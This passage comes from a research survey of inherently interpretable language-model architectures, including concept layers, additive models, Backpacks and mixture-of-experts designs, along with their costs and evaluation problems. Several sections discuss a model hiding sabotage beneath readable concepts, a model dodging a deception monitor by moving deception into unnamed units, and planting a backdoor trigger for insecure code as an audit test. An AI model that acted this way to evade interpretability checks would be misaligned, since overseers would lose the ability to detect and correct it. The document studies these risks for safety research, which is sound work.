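Taken literally, the trend implies that the models with concepts would eventually overtake the others. Madsen and colleagues conclude more modestly that the concept layer imposes a small, fixed penalty instead of one that grows with scale. Every model has the same number of concepts, so the concept layer takes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but only 4% in Steerling-8B. This handicaps the smallest models, which makes the improvement with scale look steeper than it is and could hide a modest penalty that grows with scale.

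Steerling-8B used more compute than any model in these experiments, so it is a partial check on extrapolating from them. The best fit to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61. The actual loss was 2.72, which is close but worse than predicted.

Madsen and colleagues also compared Steerling-8B with other developers' models of similar size, all from 2025 or earlier, which had used 2 to 16 times more compute. The two columns are averages over different sets of benchmarks:

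| Model | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not compared |
| LLaDA 8B (diffusion) | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling-8B scored about 10% below the average of its peers before instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, and about 26% below afterwards. The models also differ in their training data, so neither figure isolates the effect of the concept layer. Isolating that effect would require a second 8-billion-parameter model trained with the same data and compute but without the concept layer.

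### How much of a prediction has a name

A concept layer explains little if the residual does most of the work. Madsen and colleagues therefore measure the share of each score that comes from concepts:

share = (|k·W_y| + |u·W_y|) / (|k·W_y| + |u·W_y| + |r·W_y|)

The average was 87.6% before instruction tuning and 89.3% after. But this measure counts named and unnamed concepts together. In the landlord example, it is 93% for "lawyer" both in the original table and in the version with leakage, where most of the score comes from unnamed concepts. A high share therefore shows that the residual is small, but not that a person can understand the concepts behind the rest of the score.

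The residual still matters to some extent. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing it from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. However, Madsen and colleagues kept it because the smaller models they trained without a residual were weaker.

Three other measures test the concepts themselves. The first is how well the model detects the Atlas concepts in new text, and the second is how much the named and unnamed parts overlap. The third is a language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the words that a concept promotes match its label. All three improved with compute in the smaller models, as did the share from concepts. Instruction tuning, which produces the version people would talk to, barely changed Steerling-8B's rating (3.77 before, 3.81 after) but raised its overlap from 1.55 to 2.86, higher than at the end of the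 main training run.

#### The human study

Language models wrote the concept names, so Guide Labs also tested whether the names made sense to people. For each of 100 concepts, it listed the words that were unusually common in chunks with that label. Nine people saw only these words, tried to name the concept and rated how coherent the list was. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases, a borderline one in 27% and an incoherent list in 17%.

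Eight people then rated several names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where each name came from. The Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and the names written by people averaged 3.50. Names for similar concepts scored 2.72 or less, so the raters were not approving every plausible name.

Madsen and colleagues call this a pilot and note that it does not validate every concept in the list. The pilot tested the names against training text, not the trained model, so a name could accurately describe the chunks that carry a label even if the model's unit for that label has learned something slightly different.

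#### Steering compared with prompting

If the units do mean what their labels indicate, activating one should make the model write about that concept. Guide Labs tested this on 72 concepts, with a language model scoring each text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and for how well it read. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two:

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
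|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Putting the concept's name and description in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, after the main training run | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after training that included steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did, but the text read worse. At first, about a third of the concepts never activated, however strong the intervention. Madsen and colleagues concluded that the model had not been trained with such interventions, so they added some to the final stage of training. Even then, steering only matched prompting for the concept.

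### Five conditions for inherent interpretability

Madsen and colleagues set out five conditions that an inherently interpretable model should meet:

- **Nativeness:** the parts named in an explanation take part in computing the output.
- **Agreement:** the explanation predicts how an intervention will change the output, to within a stated error.
- **Validity:** training has prepared the model for the kind of intervention used.
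- **Interpretation:** the description of each part is accurate.
- **Coverage:** the named parts account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the remainder.

Two objections to Steerling-8B put these conditions to the test.

#### The network below the concepts

Everything below the concept layer is an ordinary transformer, as hard to interpret as any other. If the model is writing a login system and leaves out a password check, the concept layer might show "authentication" and "web security" at every step. It would show the same topics whether the omission was a careless mistake or deliberate sabotage, because the layers below had already determined which words to write.

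Madsen and colleagues accept this limit. They define inherent interpretability relative to particular questions, such as which concepts contributed to a word, and do not claim that people can understand the whole model. By that standard, the concept layer meets the first two conditions for changes made directly to its activations, since anyone can calculate the effect on the next word. But their steering method adds the concept's direction to earlier layers, and nobody can use a simple sum to predict how that will affect the rest of the transformer's computation.

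The model does have a tool for tracing an output back through the transformer to the prompt. It adds up gradients along a path from the mask to the actual word, which Madsen and colleagues consider valid because the model has seen both in training. But the points in between are blends of the two, which the model never saw in training, so the validity condition holds only at the ends of the path. Like other feature attribution methods, the tool also doesn't show what the model did with the words. An auditor investigating the missing password check would still need post-hoc methods for the layers below.

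#### Training a model to look interpretable

A forum post about the release, also called *Steerling-8B*, objects to training the activations to match labels. The post calls this an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the same signals that people use to check it. It raises the concern that the model could appear interpretable while the named concepts have no causal effect on its decisions.

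The first two conditions partly address this concern. A named concept's contribution is a term in the sum that produces the score, so removing it changes the score. But the concern is still reasonable, because the units in Sun and colleagues' results almost always identified the concept correctly, even when they had little effect on the text. A concept in Steerling-8B could also have a real but small causal effect, or an incomplete label. The architecture does not guarantee interpretation or coverage, so both have to be measured.

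Training can make the measurements less informative. The rating of whether concepts promote words that match their labels was a fairly independent check at first, because no loss directly rewarded those matches. The steering training then added a loss that rewards a concept for making its typical words more likely, so the rating is no longer an independent check. It rose only from 3.73 to 3.77 over that stage, so there is little sign that the training inflated it.

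The labels used so far describe text, so a unit for deception would learn to respond to passages about deception, such as the plot of a spy novel. Training would not specifically encourage the model to hide its own deception from that unit, but the unit might not respond to that deception anyway.

The danger would be greater if, as Madsen and colleagues propose for future work, rewards during later training depended on which concepts a model uses to make decisions. A model rewarded for keeping "deception" inactive could earn the reward by being honest, or by representing deception in its unnamed concepts or in the layers below, where it wouldn't affect the reward. To tell these apart, an auditor would need a test that wasn't used in training, such as a post-hoc probe of the lower layers.

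## Networks split into additive or specialised parts

A concept layer like Steerling-8B's makes only the last step of a model readable. Another approach divides the computation into parts that people can study one at a time, either by adding up separate contributions or by sending each input to a few specialised subnetworks.

### Additive models

The statisticians Hastie and Tibshirani proposed generalised additive models in 1986. These models predict an outcome by adding up one term for each input:

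F(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here f₀ is a constant and every other f is a learned curve. The earlier model of flat prices is a special case in which all the curves are straight lines. Since f₁ depends only on x₁, its contribution doesn't change with the other inputs, and a single plot shows the whole function. In neural additive models, each curve is a small neural network, but a plot still shows its output for every value of its one input, so nobody has to read the network's weights.

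An additive model cannot represent interactions between inputs. Suppose two drugs are harmless separately but raise a risk score from 0 to 10 when a patient takes both. If the data contain equal numbers of patients taking neither drug, only the first, only the second and both, the best additive fit (by squared error) predicts scores of −2.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. The plots would show each drug adding 5 to the score, when it adds 0 if taken alone and 10 if taken with the other drug.

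Some versions add a term for each pair of inputs, which people can plot as a heat map. But the number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for 10 inputs to 499,500 for 1,000, and these models still leave out interactions among three or more inputs. Additive models have no hidden part, but their plots are useful only if each input means something on its own, as age and income do, so a curve for one pixel would explain very little.

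### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

A Kolmogorov–Arnold network can represent interactions because it passes sums of curves through further curves. In the 1950s, Kolmogorov and Arnold proved that any continuous function of n inputs on a bounded region has the form

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ_q Φ_q(Σ_p φ_qp(x_p))

where p runs from 1 to n, q runs from 1 to 2n + 1, and every φ and Φ is a function of one variable. Multiplication, for example, needs only straight lines and squares:

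xy = ½(x + y)² − ½(x² + y²)

The theorem allows curves so jagged that training might never produce them. *KAN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses smooth curves and allows more than two layers of them.

The readable curves make these networks useful for symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a set of data. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with data from the formula e^(sin(πx) + y²):

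1. Train a network with five hidden nodes and a penalty that favours using few curves.
2. Remove the four nodes that turn out to be unnecessary, which leaves three curves.
3. Recognise the curves as a sine, a square and an exponential, and replace them with those functions.
4. Continue training to adjust the scale and position of each function.

The result is the original formula, with 3.14 in place of π. This works only if the curves resemble familiar functions, and *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) points out that a network can predict accurately even when they do not.

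Each curve is easy to plot, but a large network has too many for anyone to follow how they combine. Connecting 1,000 nodes to another 1,000 takes a million curves. Liu and colleagues tested these networks on small problems in mathematics and science, including one artificial function with 100 inputs. A 2026 application, *Holomorphic Neural ODEs with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Interpretable Discovery of Complex Dynamics*, uses 20 curves to model the motion of a point in a plane. Other researchers found training slow and unstable at larger sizes, so there is little reason to expect a language model built this way soon.

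### Backpack language models

Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, applied the additive idea to text. They expected a plain additive model to be too limited for language, so they let the context determine how much each term counts. A Backpack gives every word in its vocabulary several sense vectors, usually 16, which are the same in every text. To predict the word after position i, it computes

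oᵢ = Σⱼ Σₗ αₗᵢⱼ C(xⱼ)ₗ

where C(xⱼ)ₗ is sense vector l of word xⱼ, and αₗᵢⱼ is a weight that depends on the whole text so far. A fixed matrix turns oᵢ into a score for every possible next word, and the usual softmax follows.

Each sense vector therefore adds a fixed pattern of scores, and the context only changes its strength. The weights are never negative, so a sense that raises the score of "loan" in one sentence cannot lower it in another.

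#### An example with two senses

Suppose "bank" has two sense vectors, no other word contributes, and only three next words are possible. The money sense gives "loan" 4 points, "grant" 1 and "boat" 0. The river sense gives "boat" 5 points and the others 0. After "The bank approved her", the weights might be 0.9 for money and 0.1 for river. "Loan" then scores 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 0 = 3.6, "grant" scores 0.9 and "boat" scores 0.5.

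Now suppose someone edits the money sense so that "grant" gets 4 points and "loan" gets 1:

| Text so far | Money weight | River weight | "loan" | "grant" | "boat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The bank approved her", before the edit | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% | 6% | 4% |
| The same text, after the edit | 0.9 | 0.1 | 6% | 90% | 4% |
| "From the bank she could see the", before the edit | 0.1 | 0.8 | 3% | 2% | 95% |
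| The same text, after the edit | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2% | 3% | 95% |

The edit applies wherever "bank" appears, but it affects the output much only where the model gives the money sense substantial weight. A similar change to an ordinary transformer's embedding of "bank" would pass through every layer, and its effects would be hard to predict.

#### What the senses contain

Hewitt and colleagues edited the sense vectors of "MacBook" in this way, replacing their contribution to "Apple" with a contribution to "HP". The model then continued sentences about the MacBook with statements about HP.

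They also found that sense 10 of many job titles, such as "nurse" and "CEO", carried gender stereotypes. In simple prompts, the model on average gave the more likely pronoun, "he" or "she", 4.34 times the probability of the other. Removing sense 10 from the job title reduced this ratio to 2.88, and choosing the best amount to remove for each job brought it to 2.16. The closest equivalent edit to an ordinary transformer only reduced its ratio from 7.02 to 6.72. An unbiased model would have a ratio of 1, so the Backpack must carry some of the bias outside sense 10.

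Training gives each word whatever sense vectors help to predict the next word, so despite their name, they do not correspond to dictionary meanings. For example, one sense vector for "science" favours "fiction" and "denial", while another favours "settled".

#### What the context weights hide

An ordinary transformer computes the context weights, and it contains 124 million of the largest Backpack's 170 million parameters. People can see that the model used the money sense of "bank" but not why. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that this transformer could handle negation by recognising it and shifting the context weights, which would put the reasoning in the part that people cannot read. They say that no architecture, including the Backpack, is inherently interpretable.

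The 170-million-parameter Backpack predicted web text about as well as a 124-million-parameter transformer. It was better at guessing the last word of long passages (37.5% against 34.9%) but worse on a grammar test (76.3% against 81.9%). Hewitt and colleagues could not train a larger Backpack. The follow-up work that Gao and colleagues cite in their 2026 survey addressed problems other than scale. *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (2023) applied the design to Chinese, and *Model Editing with Canonical Examples* (2024) automated the editing of sense vectors.

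### Experts in ordinary language models

A mixture-of-experts layer adds up the weighted outputs of its N experts:

y = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + g_N E_N(x)

where the router sets all but a few of the g's to zero. If every expert had one recognisable job, the list of active experts would outline what the model was doing.

Models that developers built only for efficiency provide some evidence for this. *The Expert Strikes Back* tested how well a single neuron could detect each of 58 concepts. Neurons inside experts did better than those in dense models, especially when the router used a small fraction of the experts. A model with experts and about 1 billion active parameters beat a dense model from the same family with 7 billion. However, the test of each expert used only text that the router had already sent to it, so the router had done some of the sorting. The test also took the best result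 from all the experts in all the layers, which gave the models with experts more chances to do well.

The experts seemed to specialise in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, more than in broad subjects. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) reports more mixed results for the 128 experts in one layer of a model. A language model labelled one expert "Java and Android programming", but labelled others "graph algorithms and blockchain protocols" and "programming string manipulation and recipes".

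### MONET's composed experts

A single expert may cover unrelated topics because there are too few experts. *MONET* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives each layer 262,144 experts. Storing that many separately would take a great deal of memory. Park, Ahn and colleagues estimate that an earlier design with a million tiny experts would need 4.3 billion parameters per layer.

MONET saves memory by building each expert from two halves. In the simpler of its two versions, a layer stores 512 first halves and 512 second halves. Any first half can join any second half, which gives 512 × 512 = 262,144 combinations. Expert (i, j) computes

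Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼ σ(Uᵢx + bᵢ) + cⱼ

where Uᵢ and bᵢ belong to the first half, Vⱼ and cⱼ belong to the second, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Doubling the number of halves would quadruple the number of experts.

One router chooses a few first halves and another chooses a few second halves. The layer then runs every combination of the chosen halves, and each expert's weight is the product of its two halves' weights. For example, suppose the routers choose first halves 1 and 2 with weights 0.6 and 0.4, and second halves 1 and 2 with weights 0.7 and 0.3:

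| | Second half 1 (0.7) | Second half 2 (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| **First half 1 (0.6)** | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| **First half 2 (0.4)** | 0.28 | 0.12 |

This pair of routers cannot run experts (1, 1) and (2, 2) together without also running (1, 2) and (2, 1). A layer has several such pairs, which eases this restriction. Training adds one penalty for using the halves unevenly and another for spreading a token's weight over many of them.

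#### What the experts represent

Park and colleagues found experts that responded to chemical formulas, to US states and to the names of physicists in texts on electromagnetism, and one that responded to "Bay" in "Bayesian". They labelled another expert "Bay Areas", but seven of the ten examples they list for it are the word "Water" in names such as "San Diego County Water Authority", so the label doesn't describe most of what activates it.

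They also removed groups of experts to see which abilities the model lost. In a version trained on code, removing the experts that specialised in Python reduced the share of Python problems the model could solve within 100 attempts by 30.6 percentage points, compared with an average of 1.1 points for five other programming languages. Removing the JavaScript experts reduced the JavaScript score by only 9.1 points.

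Toxic language was harder to isolate. Removing the 4.1% of experts most associated with toxic language lowered the probability of toxic output on provocative prompts from 93% to 77%, with no loss on general benchmarks. Removing 14.4% lowered this probability to 56% but slightly reduced general performance. These experiments show that groups of experts specialise, but the individual experts in a group may not have clear functions.

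The largest MONET has 4.1 billion parameters. Its better version averaged 51.1% on eight benchmarks, compared with 52.0% for a LLaMA-style dense model with 3.8 billion parameters and the same amount of training text. With five worked examples in the prompt, the scores were 55.0% and 56.7%. The loss in performance is therefore small at this size. The routers and attention layers are as hard to interpret as in other transformers.

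### MoE-X and a test on chess

*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) introduces MoE-X, a design that keeps the number of experts small and makes the activity inside them sparser. Its neurons output exactly zero for negative values. In a chess model with 4,096 neurons available per token, this change reduced the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to about 166.

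The router also favours experts that will have few active neurons. Counting these directly would mean running every expert, so the router estimates the count from the average and spread of each expert's weights. If it expects an expert's neurons to receive inputs with mean μ and standard deviation s, the estimate is

expected active neurons = D × Φ(μ/s)

where D is the number of neurons in the expert and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With 2,048 neurons and μ/s = −1, for example, it expects about 325 to be active.

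Yang and colleagues trained several designs to predict the text of chess games. Chess is a useful test because researchers know the true position on the board. Coverage measures how well the best single feature detects each property of the position, and reconstruction measures how well the features together recover the board. Higher is better for both:

| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
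| Dense, similar to GPT-2 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense with softmax linear units | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| MONET (better version) | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Standard mixture of experts | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 |

All five predicted the games about equally well. Most of MoE-X's advantage over the standard design came from the new neurons, which raised reconstruction to 0.829 without the special router. The same neurons lowered both scores in a dense model, so they seem to help only when combined with experts.

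MONET and softmax linear units, both designed for interpretability, did worse than the ordinary dense model. Yang and colleagues suspect that MONET's shared halves prevent its experts from working independently, as in the example with four experts. They were testing a competitor to their own design, and they used small chess models. But the test is stricter than reading a list of examples, because the correct answers come from the board and don't have to be inferred from the model.

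The largest MoE-X language model has eight experts per layer and 555 million active parameters. It predicted web text better than GPT-2 Medium, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 14.78 against 17.19, but it used over 50% more parameters per token. Descriptions written by a language model predicted the activity of MoE-X's neurons better than that of sparse autoencoder features from the smaller GPT-2. As in MONET, the attention layers are ordinary. The router's choices are also hard to interpret, because it selects experts by expected sparsity rather than by subject.

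Labelling every expert or neuron separately could still miss meanings that depend on combinations. A comment on *Interpretable by Construction*, a progress report from a researcher developing MONET's ideas in models of under 1 billion parameters, raises this problem. If one unit is active for "dog" and another for "cat", the model could activate both to represent "bird", and neither label would show this. The researcher's models can use up to 12 experts per layer for each token, so many such combinations are possible. The researcher proposes checking whether pairs of experts are active together more often than their separate frequencies would predict. But the "dog" and "cat" units could also be active together because dogs and cats appear together in ordinary text, so someone would still have to examine each suspicious pair.

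## Why these architectures are hard to study rigorously

To study a new architecture, researchers have to train a model with it, and usually a conventional model for comparison. This makes each experiment expensive, and most studies of these designs cover only a few small models. Post-hoc tools, by contrast, can be tested on existing models. The tests in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, for example, used four language models that other people had trained.

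### Why sparse weights are slow to train

Standard training recipes may not suit a new design. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tested well over a dozen training and design choices for their weight-sparse transformers. They found that sparser models needed a higher learning rate (which controls how far each update moves the weights) and that training was unstable unless they capped the size of the gradients. Even then, many neurons never became active, which wasted part of each model.

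Current chips are also inefficient at running sparse models, whose nonzero weights are scattered. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on its tensor cores, which multiply solid blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on its general-purpose units. A sparse model can run on the tensor cores, but if 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, 99.9% of the multiplications are by zero. The general-purpose units can skip the zeros, but they are about 16 times slower and have to fetch each weight separately. Going by arithmetic speed alone, skipping should be faster when fewer than about 6% of the weights are nonzero. In practice, Gao and colleagues found it faster only below about 1%.

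Skipping zeros helps less during training. For each weight matrix, a training step involves three large multiplications:

1. One computes the layer's output.
2. One passes the gradient back to the layer before.
3. One computes how the loss depends on each weight.

Training each layer of a weight-sparse model takes three matrix multiplications, which compute the layer's output, the gradient for its inputs and the gradient for its weights. The first two can skip the weights that are zero. The third multiplies dense matrices of activations and gradients, and it has to cover every weight, including the zeros, because the algorithm uses the result to choose which connections to restore. In a dense model, the three multiplications take about the same amount of arithmetic, so training would be only three times faster even if the first two took no time. The optimiser also stores running averages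 for every weight, and the model is fully dense when training starts.

Gao and colleagues think more engineering could reduce this overhead, but they put most of it off because it would have slowed their experiments. Some chips can already speed up computation with matrices in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, but at most by a factor of two. Custom hardware would not make sparse models as efficient as dense ones either, because it would need extra wiring to bring each scattered weight to the right place.

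### What a sparse GPT-3 would cost

The OpenAI team's goal of a readable model at GPT-3's level shows what a compute penalty of 100 to 1,000 times would mean. GPT-3, which was OpenAI's leading model in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Its training text came to about 300 billion tokens. Training a dense transformer takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so GPT-3 needed about

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3 × 10²³ operations

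If the same penalty applied at this size, a sparse equivalent would need between 3 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations. A sparse model with the abilities of a 2020 system could therefore require anywhere from a third of that figure to three times as much. According to a forum post by backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Kaplan's figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. A reply to the post points out that the largest models may have used more, since the figure covers only "most" of the models.

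This estimate could be too high, because developers can now reach GPT-3's level with less compute than in 2020, and some of the same improvements might work for sparse models. It could also be too low, because the largest model in the team's scaling comparison had 14.8 million nonzero weights, almost 12,000 times fewer than GPT-3 has parameters. If the penalty grows with the tenth root of the number of nonzero weights, it would rise by only about a third across the sizes the team compared, which would be hard to notice when the estimate itself ranges from 100 to 1,000. By 175 billion nonzero weights, it would have grown by a further factor of 2.6. The estimate also covers only a single successful run, without tuning or repeats.

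### Choosing a fair comparison

To show that a new design is more readable, researchers must compare it with a dense model. They can match the two models on loss, compute or number of parameters, but usually not on all three.

Korznikov and colleagues compared their model with sparse activations to three dense ones. The scores show how well written descriptions of neurons predicted their activity, and guessing would score 50%:

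| Model | What it shares with the sparse model | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse activations | – | 86.6% | 82–91% |
| Dense, same width | Number of neurons | 66.7% | 61–72% |
| Dense, an eighth of the width | Loss | 60.5% | 55–65% |
| Dense, a thirty-second of the width | Neither | 56.5% | 51–61% |

The sparse model clearly outperforms all three baselines, but the margin depends on the baseline. It leads the model with the same width by 20 points and the one with the same loss by 26.

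The choice of what to match matters more for weight-sparse models. The OpenAI team's 16-fold difference in circuit size came from models with the same loss. This is the right comparison for asking whether a sparse model is easier to take apart than an equally capable dense one, but it ignores the extra compute the sparse model needs. With equal compute, the dense model would predict code much better, and the sparse model might have smaller circuits partly because it had learned less. Matching parameters is ambiguous, because if a sparse model has a billion weights and only a million are nonzero, its dense counterpart could have either a billion or a million.

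Two models with the same pretraining loss can also end up with different abilities. Kaplan explains that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and act as an assistant. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. A sparse and a dense model with equal losses could respond differently to reinforcement learning, and researchers who compared them only after pretraining would not see the difference.

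### Unequal tuning

Researchers tend to spend more time improving their own design than the baseline, which can make their design look better even when it isn't. Suppose two designs are equally good, and their scores vary in the same way with the training settings. A team tries 50 settings for its own design and 5 for the baseline, and reports the best result for each. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the team's design will score about 1.1 standard deviations higher on average.

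The OpenAI team's pruning method shows how much tuning can matter. The first rounds of its automatic search for settings usually gave poor results, and the last rounds gave much better ones. If the team had searched less on the dense models, those models' circuits would have looked larger than necessary. The team avoided this by giving every model the same budget of 5,120 pruning runs across the 20 tasks.

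Comparing dense and sparse models under identical settings can still be unfair, because the best settings for each may differ. Sheng and Fu gave their dense and sparse models the same 5 billion tokens and the same optimiser settings in supervised training. This removes some differences between the runs, but if sparser models need higher learning rates, as the OpenAI team found, a shared learning rate could favour the dense model. Tuning each design separately, with an equal budget, would be fairer.

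### Few seeds and few sizes

Neural networks start from random weights, so two training runs of the same design can give different results. Researchers measure this variation by repeating the training with different random seeds. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models with different widths and levels of sparsity, but used the same seed and data order for all of them. The intervals in the table above therefore cannot include variation between runs of the same design.

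Sheng and Fu used three seeds at each of five sparsity levels for some of their comparisons. Three seeds are better than one, but they still give only a rough estimate of the mean. If results are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the mean is about ±2.5 sample standard deviations with three seeds, ±1.2 with five and ±0.7 with ten.

Researchers also need several model sizes to predict how a design will scale. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes the usual pattern, in which loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute. On a graph with logarithmic axes, this is a straight line that researchers can extend to larger models. Korznikov and colleagues fitted a similar law to their 35 models:

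loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

Here M sets the width of the feed-forward blocks and K is the number of neurons that can be active at once. The fit accounts for 94% of the variation in loss. But for the most closely studied model, with M = 32 and K = 8, the formula gives a loss of about 1.44, and the actual loss was 1.466. That error is roughly half as large as the predicted effect of an eightfold increase in sparsity, since the formula gives a rise in loss of about 3% when K is cut from 64 to 8. Without repeated seeds, nobody can tell whether the formula is slightly wrong or this run had a high loss by chance.

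Extrapolating the loss trend to much larger models adds further uncertainty, especially if part of the design stays the same size, as the list of concepts did in Steerling-8B's scaling runs. Even with a good forecast of loss, we wouldn't know whether the larger model was still interpretable.

### What small models cannot show

Models small enough for researchers to train repeatedly may be too simple to have the properties that matter for alignment. The OpenAI team's sparse models have a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, and most process no more than 256 tokens at a time. The team included simple, repetitive code in the training data, hoping that interesting circuits would appear in smaller models. Korznikov and colleagues report that the neurons in their story model specialise in grammar, characters' states and simple narrative conventions. They consider abstract reasoning, world knowledge and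 long-range connections in a text beyond a model of this size.

A model that deceives its developers probably needs some representation of what the developers know and want, and there is little reason to expect one in a five-layer model trained on children's stories. Developers also shape a model's behavior mostly after pretraining. Kaplan lists honesty and harmlessness among the things models learn through reinforcement learning, but the OpenAI team studied sparse models that had no training beyond pretraining.

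Researchers could plant a simple substitute for a hidden goal. For example, they could train a small model to write insecure code whenever a comment contains a certain word, then ask someone to find the trigger by reading the weights. Failing to find it would be a serious problem for the design. Finding it would be weaker evidence in the design's favor, because a one-word trigger is much simpler than a real hidden goal.

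### Measuring readability

Even with good models to compare, researchers would have to measure readability with proxies such as sparsity, which the 2026 survey by Gao and colleagues describes as unreliable.

#### Edge counts

The number of edges in a circuit depends on the algorithm that extracts it. The OpenAI team's learned pruning found much smaller circuits than a simpler method that ranks nodes by their estimated influence on the loss. But pruned circuits can be unfaithful, so a smaller circuit is not always better. The team's overall score is also a geometric mean of edge counts, which makes it easy to overlook one very complicated circuit, even though that circuit might be the important one for alignment. For example, two circuits with 10 and 1,000 edges have the same geometric mean as two circuits with 100 edges each.

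Different proxies can also favour different models. The OpenAI team tested whether it could treat each node in a circuit as an on/off switch by replacing its activation with one of two values. If the circuit still works, nobody has to explain why a node was strongly or weakly active. For models of a fixed total size, allowing fewer nonzero weights made circuits smaller but generally made this replacement work less well, although the results were noisy. A researcher who counts edges would therefore choose a sparser model than a researcher who wants on/off nodes.

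Neither measure is the same as human understanding. One node in the bracket-counting circuit would fail the on/off test, even though people can understand its three levels, which stand for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list.

#### Automated labels

Korznikov and colleagues based their scores on 100 neurons per model. For each neuron, GPT-4o mini wrote a description from the texts that activated it most, then used the description to judge which of 20 new texts also activated it (10 did). The team cites previous research in which such scores closely matched human judgements. But the earlier test with partly random autoencoders showed that a high score does not guarantee that a feature is real.

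Testing a description on equal numbers of active and inactive texts can also make it look more precise than it is. Suppose a neuron is active in 1% of ordinary texts, and its description is right for 87% of active texts and 87% of inactive ones. Among 10,000 ordinary texts, 87 of the 100 active ones would fit the description, but so would 1,287 of the 9,900 inactive ones. Only about 6% of the texts that fit the description would activate the neuron. A description that was wrong only on active texts could also score 87% on the even split, but every text that fit it would activate the neuron, and it would miss 26% of the active texts.

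#### Tests with people

Controlled studies with human readers are rare. The OpenAI team interpreted its own circuits and picked simple ones. Korznikov and colleagues avoided choosing the easiest cases by examining 20 random neurons by hand, and they found a clear concept for every one. But they did not report a similar check of neurons from a dense model, so it is hard to know how much of this success is due to the architecture. Guide Labs' pilot study of concept names did not test the trained model itself.

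Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. Researchers could base a better test on this definition by randomly assigning people to study either a sparse or a dense model for the same amount of time, then asking them to predict the model's answers to new prompts. A third group should see only examples of the model's behaviour, because people can often guess what a model will do without looking inside it.

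Such a study would need only about 150 independent predictions per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 75% correct predictions at the usual 5% significance level. Predictions by the same person are not fully independent, so the real number would be higher. Finding participants with enough expertise could be harder than paying for the models.

### Predicting what a model will learn

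Some proponents of inherently interpretable architectures recommend testing understanding throughout the research instead of only at the end. Researchers would begin with a system small enough to understand fully, and then repeat four steps:

1. Enlarge the system slightly or add one new feature.
2. Predict what it will learn, and how quickly, from its design, training data, objective and training time.
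3. Train it and compare the result with the prediction.
4. Enlarge it again if the prediction was good enough. Otherwise, improve the theory first.

The steps should become smaller as the system approaches human abilities. Proponents favour starting with neuro-symbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols, because the effects of changing one module are easier to trace. They also expect much of the predictive power to come from understanding the training data rather than the architecture.

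This would be a stricter test than most current work faces. The OpenAI team correctly predicted that its model would fail on long nested lists, but only after training the model and studying its circuit. The stricter test would have required predicting, before training, that the model would learn to count brackets by averaging. Such predictions are difficult even for simple tasks. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small transformer that learned modular addition, the kind of arithmetic used on a clock face. The network used Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as waves, rather than carrying digits as a person might. Researchers understood this method only in retrospect.

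Correct predictions show understanding of a model only if they are about mechanisms or specific behaviour. Scaling laws, for example, can forecast a model's loss without any knowledge of how it works. Researchers should also make the same predictions for a dense model trained on the same data, because they might predict it just as well if most of the predictive power comes from the data. They also need to decide in advance how accurate a prediction must be, or they could lower the standard after seeing the result.

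Scaling up in small steps would require many rounds but not much extra compute. Going from 14.8 million nonzero weights to 175 billion takes about 14 doublings. If compute grows with the square of model size, as it does when researchers increase the training data in proportion, all the earlier rounds together would use about a third as much compute as the last one. The greater demand would be on researchers' time, since the OpenAI team needed about a day to interpret each simple circuit. Even with small steps, a model could unexpectedly learn a new strategy between one size and the next.

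### What a convincing study would include

A study that could settle whether one of these designs is more useful for alignment than a dense model would need:

- two dense baselines, one with the same loss and one with the same training compute, each with as large a tuning budget as the new design
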